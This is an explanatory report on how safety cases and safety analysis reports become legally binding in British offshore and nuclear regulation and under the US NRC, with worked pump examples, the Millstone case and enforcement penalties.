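# Safety cases as enforceable claims: how regulators treat gaps between stated and actual practice

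## What is a safety case, and how can its statements become binding?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation, aircraft, operation or system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The operator prepares the safety case and, in some industries, may not start work until a regulator has accepted it. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear sites and for offshore oil and gas platforms, and its armed forces have used them for aircraft. Other countries put much of the same content into documents with other names. More recently, developers of advanced AI have begun to publish documents describing how they test their systems and what dangers they guard against.

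A plant's practice may drift from the description in such a document over the years, or the description may have been wrong from the start. The legal consequences depend on how the description became binding on the company, and often on what the company knew.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, expects a safety case to lead the reader from claims, through arguments, to evidence. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, defines a claim as an assertion that the company can show to be true with appropriate confidence. It gives the example that nuclear fuel remains an intact barrier to the release of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate.

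An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to the evidence, with its assumptions and limits stated. For the fuel, the argument might be that the metal tube around it stays whole because the tube does not fail below a certain temperature, and the cooling system keeps it below that temperature in every anticipated fault. Evidence is the set of facts that support the argument. Here it would include laboratory tests on the metal, calculations of the temperature in each fault, checks on the computer code used for those calculations, and records of how the cooling equipment has performed in service.

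The argument in a safety case relies partly on routine details. If cooling depends on a standby pump, the argument must include a figure for how reliably the pump starts, which assumes that staff test it at a certain interval. ONR therefore expects a case to identify the operating limits, inspections, maintenance and tests that follow from its reasoning. A stated test interval is then both a premise in the argument and an instruction to the maintenance crew.

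### Who writes it, who reviews it and who owns it

Designers, the company's own engineers and outside consultants may all draft parts of a safety case, but the duty holder always owns it because it is the organisation legally responsible for safety. ONR takes ownership to mean that the duty holder must understand the assumptions in the case, have the technical ability to act on work that others did for it, and involve the people who will use the document so that it reflects how they really operate.

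ONR illustrates the alternative with the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 service personnel. In the 2009 report of his independent review, Charles Haddon-Cave criticised owners who routinely hand their safety cases to consultants with little practical knowledge of the equipment. Operators at the RAF's Kinloss base did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed, so they could hardly follow any procedures in it. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

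ONR expects nuclear duty holders to reassess their safety cases at least every ten years unless they can justify a longer gap. Offshore, the interval is five years, and an independent verifier also examines the equipment on which safety depends. Regulators assess the case too, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, told its offshore inspectors in *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". A company has to "show" the required matters rather than "prove" them, and HSE accepts the case on the information in it, without verifying that information. This guidance concerns an earlier version of the offshore rules, which also made acceptance a condition of operating. Inspectors visit later, but at acceptance the regulator relies largely on what the company says, which is a good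 reason for the law to attach consequences to those statements.

### Departure, inaccuracy and overstatement

A hypothetical company states in its safety document that staff test a standby pump every month, but they actually test it every three months.

This is a **departure**, a difference between practice or equipment and what the duty holder's safety document says. It may also be an **inaccuracy**, untrue or incomplete information given to a regulator or kept for it. If the company advertises monthly testing to its customers, it is also making an **overstatement**, a public claim about safety that is stronger than the facts or evidence behind it.

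Timing often separates a departure from an inaccuracy. Suppose the crew tested monthly when the company sent its document to the regulator, but slipped to quarterly a year later. The document was true when sent, so at first there is only a departure. If the company repeats the monthly figure in its next submission, it adds an inaccuracy. There can also be an inaccuracy without a departure, when a company does everything its document says but the document misdescribes the plant, perhaps because the builders changed something that nobody wrote down.

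### Four ways in which the words come to bind

A company has general duties to keep people safe whatever its safety document says, but a specific promise in that document, such as a monthly test, is binding only if another rule makes it so. Such rules commonly come from four sources.

**A licence or approval can turn statements in a safety case into binding conditions.** Nobody may operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a site licence, and ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). One condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and others cover how the licensee produces and reviews its safety cases. How much of a safety case binds the licensee depends on which parts of it the conditions incorporate.

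**A statute can require the duty holder to follow its own safety case.** This duty applies to every company in the industry, so the regulator does not need to copy particular promises into each licence.

**The law can punish untrue information through a duty of accuracy.** Section 33 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, Britain's main workplace safety statute, makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement when purporting to supply information that safety law requires, or when seeking a document such as an approval. Intentionally making a false entry in a record that safety law requires is a separate offence. Some regimes go further. For example, American nuclear licensees can break the rule on accurate information without intending to deceive.

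**General law can punish deception.** It applies even to companies that hold no licence and have no safety regulator. It protects the people the company addressed, mainly consumers and investors, and the test is whether the statement would mislead them.

### The offshore duty to conform

Britain's offshore rules are an unusually plain example of a law that orders operators to follow their own documents. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), an operator may not run a production platform until it has prepared a safety case, sent it to the authorities (normally at least six months ahead) and had it accepted. The safety case must show, among other things, that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks.

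Regulation 28 makes the safety case binding by requiring the duty holder to ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in its "current safety case", so far as these "may affect the health and safety of persons or the environment". The "current" case is the accepted one, with any revisions that have since taken effect. A revision that makes a material change takes effect only once the authorities accept it, and the duty holder must normally send it to them three months in advance. The duty holder therefore cannot drop an important procedure just by rewriting the safety case. Minor revisions need no acceptance.

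Regulation 28 contains no reference to knowledge or intention. The accused company has two defences, and must prove whichever one it relies on:

- in the particular circumstances, following the procedure was not in the best interests of people's health and safety, and there was not enough time to revise the safety case; or
- the offence happened because somebody else broke a duty to cooperate under separate offshore management regulations, and the company itself had taken every reasonable precaution and worked with due diligence to see that people followed the procedure.

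A sincere belief that the crew were following the procedure is not one of the listed defences. On indictment, the route for serious cases, the maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. In the lower courts, the maximum prison term is three months in England and Wales and twelve months in Scotland. The duty predates 2015. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992) already contained it, with nearly identical defences.

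Enforcement is milder than the penalties suggest. HSE told inspectors to use the earlier version of the duty for significant matters, and not to pursue oversights and details that pose no serious risk. It also discouraged exemptions. Companies should write realistic limits into their cases and submit a revision when their arrangements need to change.

A typical response to a departure is an improvement notice, an order to put a breach right by a set date. HSE served one on Shell in May 2023 over the Shearwater platform in the North Sea. Energy Voice (2023) reported that inspectors had found safety case and risk assessment arrangements were "not being followed or are not considered to be appropriate arrangements". The first fault lies in the practice and the second in the arrangements themselves. HSE had recorded similar issues at the platform in August 2022 but still gave Shell until 22 August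 2023 to comply.

After a leak, prosecutors may have more direct charges available than a breach of the duty to conform. Shell installed pipework for short-term use on its Brent Charlie platform and was due to remove it in 2010, but the pipework stayed in place until May 2017, when it failed and released 200 kg of gas and 1,550 kg of crude oil. A court fined the company £560,000 in November 2025, according to HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* (2025). Shell pleaded guilty to two charges under the offshore fire and explosion regulations, not under the duty to conform. One prosecution cannot establish a pattern, but this one suggests that the duty may be most useful before an accident, when an inspector can point only to the gap between document and practice.

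### One pump, four routes

In the invented pump example, much depends on how the statement becomes binding, but the physical fact is the same in every case and matters for safety. If faults arise at a steady, low rate and stay hidden until the next test, stretching the interval between tests from one month to three roughly triples the chance that the pump will be out of order when somebody needs it.

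If a licence condition requires the company to test at the interval in its safety document, quarterly testing breaches the condition when the document sets a shorter interval. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, breaching a condition of an approval issued under health and safety regulations is an offence regardless of what the company knew. If the condition requires only that the company have an adequate safety case, an engineer has to redo the argument with the longer interval. If a second pump can do the same job, the case may still be adequate, and the missed tests may not breach any condition.

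The engineer's answer matters less if the same pump is on a North Sea platform. Testing a pump that supplies firefighting water is a procedure that may affect people's safety, so the operator breaks regulation 28 when the crew skips a monthly test, even if every manager onshore believes the tests are going ahead. The operator might have a defence for one month in which a gas leak made the pump room too dangerous to enter. It would struggle to use that defence for a year of quarterly testing, because it had time to revise the case. If it had made an effective revision first, the quarterly tests would comply.

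Liability on the third route depends on whether a document is false and on the state of mind of the person who wrote or sent it. An accurate log with four entries a year proves the departure from the promised monthly tests but contains nothing false. A clerk who enters twelve tests by mistake has not committed the British offence of making a false entry, because that offence requires intention. A supervisor who invents the eight missing tests commits a crime. It is also a crime to send the regulator a safety case that promises monthly tests if the sender knows that the crew tests quarterly and means to go on doing so, or does not care whether the statement is true. HSE calls an intentionally inaccurate case "a serious contravention", because the basis for acceptance would be incorrect.

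The penalty schedule of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets a maximum of two years in prison, a fine, or both on indictment for false statements and false entries, the same as for breaking the offshore duty to conform. To convict for a false entry, the prosecutor must prove a state of mind, but for an offshore departure such as skipping tests, proof of the departure is enough. British offshore law therefore treats even an innocent departure as criminal on paper, though the regulator may choose to respond with a notice. American nuclear regulation uses civil sanctions for ordinary violations and prosecution for wilful ones.

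Suppose instead that no licence, statute or regulator applies to the company. Its internal manual, which no law requires, says it tests every pump monthly, but it tests quarterly. Nobody outside the company has relied on the manual, and the gap by itself violates nothing. If the sales department then tells customers that the company tests every pump every month, general deception law may apply, because the claim is specific, false and checkable against the logs. If the department had written only that the company cares deeply about safety, a court would probably call the statement puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on. AI developers were in much the same position until the AI laws of 2025 and 2026. They published detailed safety documents without a licence to operate, and general deception law was the main way to hold them to those documents.

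## What must a nuclear safety case state?

British and American regulators ask for much the same information about a nuclear plant, but in different documents. A British licensee writes a safety case and derives operating rules from it. An American licensee writes a final safety analysis report (FSAR), which describes the plant and analyses its safety, and operates under separate technical specifications.

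### The British licence conditions

Three of the 36 standard licence conditions set the main duties. Condition 14 requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements for the production and assessment of safety cases". ONR's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), a guide for inspectors, recommends that qualified people who had no part in writing the case review it, and that the licensee guard against known causes of poor cases, such as programme pressure and incentive schemes. If ONR finds significant problems in a case that has already passed the licensee's own reviews, inspectors should suspect the licensee's process as well as the document.

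Condition 15 requires periodic review of the safety case, and condition 23 requires the case to be adequate. In it, the licensee must demonstrate that the operation is safe and identify "the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety", known as operating rules. The licensee must keep to those rules at all times. ONR can require the licensee to submit particular rules for approval, and the licensee may not alter an approved rule without ONR's consent. In its August 2026 guide to inspecting under condition 23, ONR interprets "at all times" practically, accepting a check once per shift for some rules.

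Under ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, condition 23 applies to every limit in the safety case, "explicit or implicit", so a licensee cannot avoid it by leaving a limit unlabelled. Even an assumption inside a calculation, such as how often the crew performs a task, may therefore be an operating rule.

### Required content

ONR rewrote its main safety case guide in June 2026. According to 39 Essex Chambers, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce had complained in 2025 that safety cases were becoming longer, more technical and more complex. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the new guide as a way to return safety cases to their original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk. The guide merges two older ones and cuts repetition, but does not fundamentally change the standards for safety cases.

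ONR expects the licensee to describe the plant as it really is, then work out systematically what could go wrong, how likely each fault is and what would follow. This analysis identifies the safety functions, the things the plant must always be able to do, such as removing heat from the fuel. The licensee must then show that its equipment, staff and procedures can deliver those functions in normal operation, in faults and in accidents. It must also show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Under this general British standard, a company must take a further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

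The case should also cover radioactive waste, decommissioning, and reliance on outside services such as power and water. It should include training requirements and emergency plans, as well as the operating limits, maintenance, and tests that follow from its argument.

ONR wants a case to be accurate, usable, complete, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced, forward-thinking and implementable. An accurate case reflects the plant's current state, including the combined effect of past modifications. Typical failures are differences between the design and the plant as built, ageing that the case omits, and authors who do not know the facility. A case is implementable if its users can find the limits, instructions and maintenance requirements and put them into practice. ONR's warning signs include requirements scattered through the text and important safety measures that were never implemented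 at the plant.

These expectations are guidance to inspectors and do not themselves bind the licensee. The licensee's legal duty is to have an "adequate" case, and inspectors use the guide to judge whether a case is adequate.

### Optimism, uncertainty and weakness

A balanced case includes evidence against the plant as well as for it. ONR expects the licensee to identify significant optimism, uncertainty or weakness in the design and in the safety case. The licensee should explain what measures it has taken or could have taken for each weakness, and what it is doing or will do about each unresolved safety issue.

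Engineers often deal with uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions, for example that a pump delivers less water than it did in tests. ONR wants these assumptions to be conservative enough to cover the uncertainty, but not so conservative in combination that the analysis gives an unrealistic result.

The guide also describes unbalanced safety cases. These start from the assumption that the plant is safe, and play down difficulties or dismiss them with weak arguments. They defer easy fixes to an action plan with no firm dates, or use a low calculated probability to justify doing nothing. Many of these faults involve no false statement, so a case can be accurate line by line and still be inadequate because of what it leaves out or how it weighs what it includes.

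### From a claim to an instruction

ONR uses four emergency feed pumps to explain how operating rules work. If the normal water supply fails, these pumps send water to the boilers that carry heat away from the reactor. The permitted numbers of pumps and the 24-hour period below come from ONR's example, and the other details are invented to complete the chain.

The claim is that the plant can still remove the reactor's heat after it loses its normal water supply. The argument is that two pumps provide enough water, so a plant with four can cope if one is under repair and another fails to start. The argument holds only if the pumps are reliable, and the reliability figure assumes that staff test each pump every month. The evidence includes flow calculations, commissioning tests and records of past starts.

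The licensee derives an operating rule from this argument that all four pumps must be available while the reactor is at power. The rule can allow time for repairs. With three pumps available, the reactor might be permitted to run for another 24 hours, perhaps at reduced power or with extra checks on other systems. With two, the permitted time is shorter. If the crew cannot restore the pumps in time, they must shut the reactor down in a controlled way.

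The monthly test becomes a maintenance requirement that specifies the flow each pump must reach to pass. It goes into the plant maintenance schedule, and condition 28 of the licence obliges the licensee to carry out tests within the intervals in that schedule. A written instruction sets out for the technician which valves to open, how to start the pump, what to record and whom to call if it fails. Condition 24 requires the licensee to follow such instructions for operations that may affect safety.

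ONR calls this link between the case and the work a "golden thread". Engineers can follow it in either direction. For example, an engineer who wants to test quarterly instead of monthly can trace the monthly interval back to the reliability figure and see which part of the argument needs new evidence.

Operating rules often leave a wide margin of safety, so a breach is weak evidence of how close a plant came to an accident. In another of ONR's examples, analysis shows that a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, can safely hold four canisters of plutonium, but does not show that five would be safe. The ultimate safety limit is therefore four. The rule for normal work allows only one, and further safety measures prevent more than two. A worker who puts in a second canister breaks the operating rule, but the plutonium is still well short of a chain reaction.

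### Periodic review

Licensees usually meet condition 15, and ONR's ten-year expectation, through a periodic safety review. The licensee compares the plant with current standards, checks that its safety documents are still valid and that staff follow them, and judges whether the equipment will stay fit until the next review. Under the typical timetable in ONR's guide, the licensee finishes planning about two years before submitting the review, and ONR gives its decision about a year after submission. By then, the licensee should usually have made the necessary improvements.

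The licensee must act on a major shortfall at once, without waiting for the review to finish. For other shortfalls, the licensee has an incentive to be candid, because ONR expects to be able to avoid using its formal powers if the licensee openly identifies them and proposes short-term and long-term remedies. In its October 2026 annual report, ONR listed the need for periodic safety review improvements at Sizewell B among the signs that the industry needed "stronger and more sustained delivery", according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

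### The new Safety Assessment Principles

The Safety Assessment Principles are the broader standards that ONR inspectors use to judge safety cases. The current edition dates from 2014. ONR consulted on a replacement until 18 September 2026, and its *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final version.

The 2014 edition of ONR's safety assessment principles, quoted in ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), calls for a case that is "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) replaces that wording with the nine qualities from the June guide. It also includes a principle on uncertainty and an expectation that licensees disclose any substantial use of artificial intelligence in preparing a case.

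The draft would also introduce "regulatory focus levels", which are levels of risk low enough that inspectors should not press for further improvement. For radiation doses to people outside the site in normal operation, ONR (2026) proposes a level of 0.1 millisieverts a year. The corresponding objective in the 2014 edition is 0.02. The legal duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable would remain, but ONR would pay less attention to it at very low doses.

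### The American documents

Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.34, an applicant for a conventional American nuclear operating licence must submit a final safety analysis report (FSAR). The report must describe the plant, present its design bases and operating limits, and analyse the safety of the equipment and of the plant as a whole. The design bases are the functions that equipment must perform and the values the designers had to meet, such as a minimum flow of water.

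The technical specifications are much shorter. The applicant derives them from the safety analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes them part of the licence. Under 10 CFR 50.36 they cover:

- safety limits and the settings at which protective systems act;
- limiting conditions for operation, such as the number of pumps that must be available;
- surveillance requirements, meaning the tests and inspections that confirm those conditions;
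- important design features; and
- administrative controls.

If the plant does not meet a limiting condition, the licensee must shut the reactor down or take the remedial action that the specifications allow. Britain adopted this approach from the United States when Sizewell B was built, and later extended it to its gas-cooled reactors. The British limits still count as operating rules under condition 23.

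The applicant must also explain the reasons for most technical specifications. Under 50.36, however, these "bases" do not become part of the specifications.

### When an American licensee must ask first

An FSAR contains far more detail than the technical specifications. If every change to something it describes needed NRC approval, both the plant and the regulator would struggle to get anything done. 10 CFR 50.59 lets a licensee make many changes without that approval. As of May 2025, the rule worked as follows.

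The licensee first checks whether a more specific regulation governs the change, as one does for security plans. It then checks whether the change requires amending the technical specifications. If it does, the licensee needs NRC approval.

If not, the licensee screens the change by asking whether it affects a design function described in the FSAR, how staff or equipment perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, explains in *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Implementation* (2000) that only adverse effects call for a full evaluation.

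In that evaluation, the licensee asks whether the change would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already evaluated in the FSAR;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
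5. make possible a type of accident that the FSAR does not cover;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the FSAR;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains fission products, such as the metal tubes around the fuel; or
8. depart from a method of calculation that the FSAR uses to establish the design bases or analyse safety.

If any answer is yes, the licensee needs a licence amendment before making the change. If every answer is no, it may make the change without one. It must keep a written evaluation with its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

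Suppose an FSAR describes a standby pump that reaches full flow 20 seconds after the signal to start, and the accident analysis allows 25 seconds. The licensee wants to fit a sturdier valve that opens more slowly, which would raise the time to 22 seconds. The technical specifications contain no figure for this time. A slower start is an adverse effect, so the licensee must answer all eight questions. If the new valve is at least as reliable as the old one and fails in the same ways, malfunctions become no more likely and their results no worse. Accidents are no more frequent, and their calculated consequences stay the same because the analysis already allowed 25 seconds. The barrier limits and calculation methods do not change. The licensee can therefore fit the valve without approval and record the new figure in the FSAR.

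**A change that needs approval.** The licensee also wants to test the pump quarterly. The FSAR gives a monthly interval, which in this example is not in the technical specifications. As in the earlier pump example, the longer interval roughly triples the chance of a hidden failure. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidelines treat an increase as more than minimal if it more than doubles the calculated likelihood of a malfunction. The answer to the second question is therefore yes, and the licensee must apply for an amendment. The NRC might well grant it, since the 50.59 test determines only whether the change needs NRC approval, not whether it is safe enough.

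### The end of the "unreviewed safety question"

Before the 1999 revision, a licensee had to determine whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction "may be increased", if a new type of accident or malfunction became possible, or if the change reduced the margin of safety defined in the basis for a technical specification.

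Read literally, "may be increased" covered even a tiny increase. The margin of safety was also hard to determine, because the bases did not always define one. In 1999 the NRC dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", allowed minimal increases, and replaced the margin test with the questions about barrier limits and calculation methods. The new version took effect for power reactors in 2001.

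Many minimal increases can add up, because the licensee compares each change with the FSAR as already updated. The industry guidelines partly address this for radiation doses by limiting each increase to a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 5, the first change can add at most 2 units and the next at most 1.8, so repeated changes approach the limit without reaching it. There is no equally simple ceiling on the likelihood of a malfunction.

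### Keeping the FSAR up to date

10 CFR 50.71(e) requires the licensee to update the FSAR to include the effects of plant changes, new safety analyses and its 50.59 evaluations. In the 2025 text, updates were due every year or within six months after each refuelling outage, with no more than 24 months between them. 10 CFR 50.9 requires the information that licensees give the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects.

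A licensee can update the final safety analysis report (FSAR) without reassessing the plant against modern standards. The United States has no general equivalent of Britain's ten-yearly review. It relies on continuing oversight, new requirements when the NRC considers them justified, and a review of ageing when a licensee applies to extend its licence.

These rules may be changing. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, including 50.59 and 50.71(e). Proposed rules were due within nine months and final rules within eighteen, by 23 November 2026. A licensee should therefore check the current text before relying on the 2025 wording.

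### Which statements bind?

The same facts about a pump can have different legal force in the two countries.

| Statement | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Four pumps must be available at power | Binding as an operating rule if the safety case depends on it | Binding if it is in the technical specifications |
| Staff test each pump monthly | Binding through the maintenance schedule, and possibly as an operating rule | Binding if the technical specifications require it; if it is only in the FSAR, the licensee must apply 50.59 before changing it |
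| The pump reaches full flow in 20 seconds | Descriptive, unless the argument makes it a limit | Usually descriptive, but the licensee must apply 50.59 before changing it and then update the FSAR |
| Four pumps are necessary because one may fail during repairs | Descriptive, as part of the argument | Descriptive, as part of the bases |

In Britain, a statement's force depends largely on its role in the safety argument, while in the United States it depends more on which document contains it. Binding limits are easier to find under the American approach, but a British licensee has less room to avoid enforcement of an important limit by describing it as background. An American licensee that stops doing what its FSAR describes, without first completing the evaluation that 50.59 requires, may still break the law, even if the change would have passed all eight questions.

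## What happens when a nuclear plant does not match its safety documents?

When a plant does not match its safety documents, the licensee has to change one or the other, and the regulator has to decide whether to penalize the licensee for the period of the mismatch. The American regulator, the NRC, adopted a policy on this problem in October 1996, during a scandal over the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The British regulator, ONR, handles such mismatches with the same enforcement model it uses for other breaches.

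### Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran Millstone's three reactors through its subsidiaries. When a reactor stops for refuelling, the crew moves used fuel into a pool of water, which must carry away the heat the fuel still produces. The safety documents for Unit 1 described moving about a third of the fuel as normal practice. For years, crews routinely moved all of it. They also started sooner after shutdown than the safety analysis assumed, so the fuel was hotter.

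George Galatis, an engineer at the company, pressed managers about this for several years. In August 1995 he and a campaign group petitioned the NRC, and *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. The affair embarrassed the NRC too, because its staff had known about the practice and had not stopped it.

All three reactors were out of service by April 1996. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again. In December 1997 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $2.1 million for violations at the plant, the agency's largest up to then. In 1999 two Northeast Utilities subsidiaries pleaded guilty to federal crimes, some of which involved false statements to the NRC, and agreed to pay $10 million. The long shutdowns cost the company far more than either penalty.

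In *Policy and Procedure for Enforcement Actions; Departures From FSAR* (1996), the NRC explained that it had been paying closer attention to whether licensees kept to their final safety analysis reports (FSARs), and that both it and the licensees had found "numerous failures to conform to these documents". Many operating licences include a finding that the plant is as its FSAR describes, so if the plant is different, that finding is wrong.

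### Which rule does a departure break?

Most sentences in an FSAR are not conditions of the licence, so the NRC has to show that a departure broke some other rule. In 1996 it identified these possibilities:

- 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on changes that need prior approval, if the licensee changed equipment or a procedure without the required evaluation;
- 10 CFR 50.71(e), if the licensee failed to update the FSAR after a change;
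- 10 CFR 50.9, if the mismatch means that the FSAR contains inaccurate or incomplete information; and
- the underlying safety regulation, if the FSAR explains how the licensee will comply with it and the licensee does something else.

Section 50.59 is mainly about changes that a licensee proposes to make, so it is an awkward fit when the plant has never matched its FSAR. For example, builders may have installed a smaller pipe than the FSAR describes before the plant ever ran. The NRC treats this as a "de facto" change from the description and still cites the licensee under 50.59.

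Some departures break no rule. Suppose a company promises in its FSAR to finish a study of pump vibration by a certain date, but finishes late. If no regulation requires the study and the company has not changed the plant, its procedures or its tests, the NRC may send only a Notice of Deviation. The notice carries no fine and asks the company to explain the lapse and describe how it will correct it.

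### How serious is the violation?

When the NRC finds a violation, it assigns a severity level based on the violation's significance for safety and its significance for regulation, which can differ. The 1996 policy added examples for departures from the FSAR, and these examples rely on the older "unreviewed safety question" test.

| Level | Degree of concern | Example | Base penalty in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
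| I | Most serious | No example specific to FSAR departures | $110,000 |
| II | Very significant | Several unapproved changes that needed approval, with problems in many areas, some affecting whether required equipment could work | $88,000 |
| III | Significant | One change that needed a licence amendment and did not get one | $55,000 |
| IV | More than minor | An isolated failure to write down an evaluation that the licensee did carry out | Normally none |
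| Minor | Little or none | Moving sanitary sewer lines without an evaluation | None |

The NRC used sewer lines as an example because 10 CFR 50.59 applies to everything described in a plant's final safety analysis report (FSAR), including things that have no bearing on safety. It contrasted them with natural gas pipelines, which could explode.

Many small failures can add up to a Level III violation if they show that the licensee is not controlling changes properly. The NRC considers how long the failures lasted, how many there were, which equipment they affected and what consequences they could have had. If the licensee has already corrected both the cause and the effects, the same failures may count only as a Level IV violation.

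An out-of-date FSAR can also be a Level III violation if someone relies on it. In the NRC's example, a licensee properly removes a piece of equipment but leaves it in the FSAR. An engineer later evaluates another change, assuming the equipment is still there, and wrongly concludes that the change needs no approval.

### Why a harmless change can still be a serious violation

If a licensee skips the 50.59 evaluation, is caught, and then does the evaluation and finds that the change was acceptable, the NRC would generally give it no credit for the later evaluation. The failure is still a Level III violation if the licensee would have needed an extensive evaluation before it could reasonably expect the change to pass.

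The NRC conceded that not every unreviewed safety question is a significant safety issue, but argued that until someone examines the question, nobody knows whether the safety decision behind the licence still holds. The company ran the plant without knowing this, and a later favourable answer does not change what it knew at the time.

Penalizing paperwork violations serves a purpose even when the plant was never in danger. If a regulator fined licensees only for changes that turned out badly, it would reward them for guessing, since most guesses about small changes would be right. But if there was never a reasonable likelihood that the change could raise a safety question, the NRC treats the violation as minor and takes no formal action.

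### Fix the plant or justify it

The licensee has to deal with the equipment before anyone decides on a penalty. Under the 1996 policy, the NRC normally treats corrective action for a 50.59 violation as prompt and comprehensive only if the licensee follows a set sequence of steps.

The licensee first promptly decides whether the equipment is operable, meaning whether it can perform its safety function in the condition it was found in. The licensee can then either restore the plant to match the FSAR, using the corrective action process that federal quality assurance rules require, or, if it wants to keep the plant as it is, promptly carry out the missing 50.59 evaluation.

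The standby pump in the earlier example reaches full flow in 20 seconds according to the FSAR, and the accident analysis allows 25. Suppose an engineer discovers that somebody fitted a slower valve years ago without an evaluation, and the pump now takes 22 seconds. The pump is operable because it still meets the 25-second limit. The licensee can put back a faster valve, or evaluate the slower one and, if the change needs no approval, correct the FSAR.

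If the pump takes 27 seconds, the existing analysis no longer supports a finding that it is operable. Both departures from the FSAR are the same kind of mistake, but in the second case, if the technical specifications require the pump, their time limit for repairs starts to run.

Leaving the slower valve in place while managers debate what to do is risky even at 22 seconds. The NRC regards the violation as continuing until the licensee has taken these steps, and it can impose a penalty for each day the violation continues.

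### The penalty for waiting to be caught

The NRC gave licensees two years, until October 1998, to check their plants against their final safety analysis reports. After that, it intended to raise the penalties for Level II and Level III departures from those reports. The penalty for each departure could start at $110,000, which was then the legal maximum for one violation on one day, and the NRC would give particular weight to who had found the problem.

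The NRC illustrated this with a single Level III violation lasting more than one day, which it counted as two days:

- If the NRC found the violation, the penalty could be $110,000 for each day, or $220,000.
- If the licensee found it but did not qualify for leniency, the penalty could be the ordinary $55,000 for each day, or $110,000.
- If the licensee found it through a voluntary review and did qualify, there would normally be no penalty.

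The legal maximum was far higher than any of these fines. At $110,000 a day, a departure that had lasted ten years could in theory have led to a fine of about $400 million. The NRC counted two days, choosing a sum that a power company would notice but could easily pay.

The leniency came from an existing policy on old design faults, which the NRC had written to encourage companies to look for problems that routine tests would miss. It covered violations up to and including Level II. The licensee had to describe its review publicly in writing, correct the problem thoroughly and look for others with the same cause. Even an informal effort could count, such as an employee asking an awkward question. Leniency would not normally apply if:

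- the NRC found the violation, unless the licensee's own review would probably have found it and was due to finish within the two years;
- the violation came to light through an accident or other event, or through a test that the licensee had to do anyway;
- the licensee already knew about the departure and had failed to correct it;
- the violation was wilful;
- the licensee failed to make a report that the discovery required; or
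- the licensee did not correct the problem thoroughly or widen its search.

The two-year limit applied to violations that the NRC found first. A licensee that found its own violation after the limit could still ask for leniency, so it had some reason to keep looking.

Under these terms, a company could earn leniency if its managers acted on an employee's warning, because the company had then found its own problem. If they did nothing, the warning became evidence that the company knew about the problem, and it could lose leniency. Millstone's managers had heard about the fuel transfers from one of their own engineers years before the NRC intervened, so a company in their position would have had little chance of qualifying. Whether such terms lead companies to find more problems is discussed later.

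### Policy and penalties in 2026

The NRC has revised its enforcement policy many times since 1996. Since 2000 it has rated most violations at operating reactors by their effect on safety, using colours from green to red. It kept the older severity levels for violations that are wilful, have actual consequences or interfere with its oversight, including changes made without the approval 50.59 requires. Skipped 50.59 evaluations are therefore still rated by severity level, which is appropriate because they may have no effect on safety.

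The latest revision of the NRC's enforcement policy took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026), after the commissioners approved it in November 2025. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the commissioners also authorised more flexibility in adjusting certain base penalties, and told staff to propose any further changes that follow from Executive Order 14300, which prompted the current rewrite of NRC regulations. In July 2026 the NRC updated the manual its staff use to apply the policy. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists a new "graded approach" to the internal panels that decide cases and more guidance on violations that licensees dispute.

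The maximum penalty for one violation on one day has grown mostly through inflation adjustments. It had reached $140,000 by 2016, when Congress's new method of adjustment doubled it to $280,469 (NRC, 2016). It is now $372,240, unchanged from the previous year because a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data that the formula needs (NRC, *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026).

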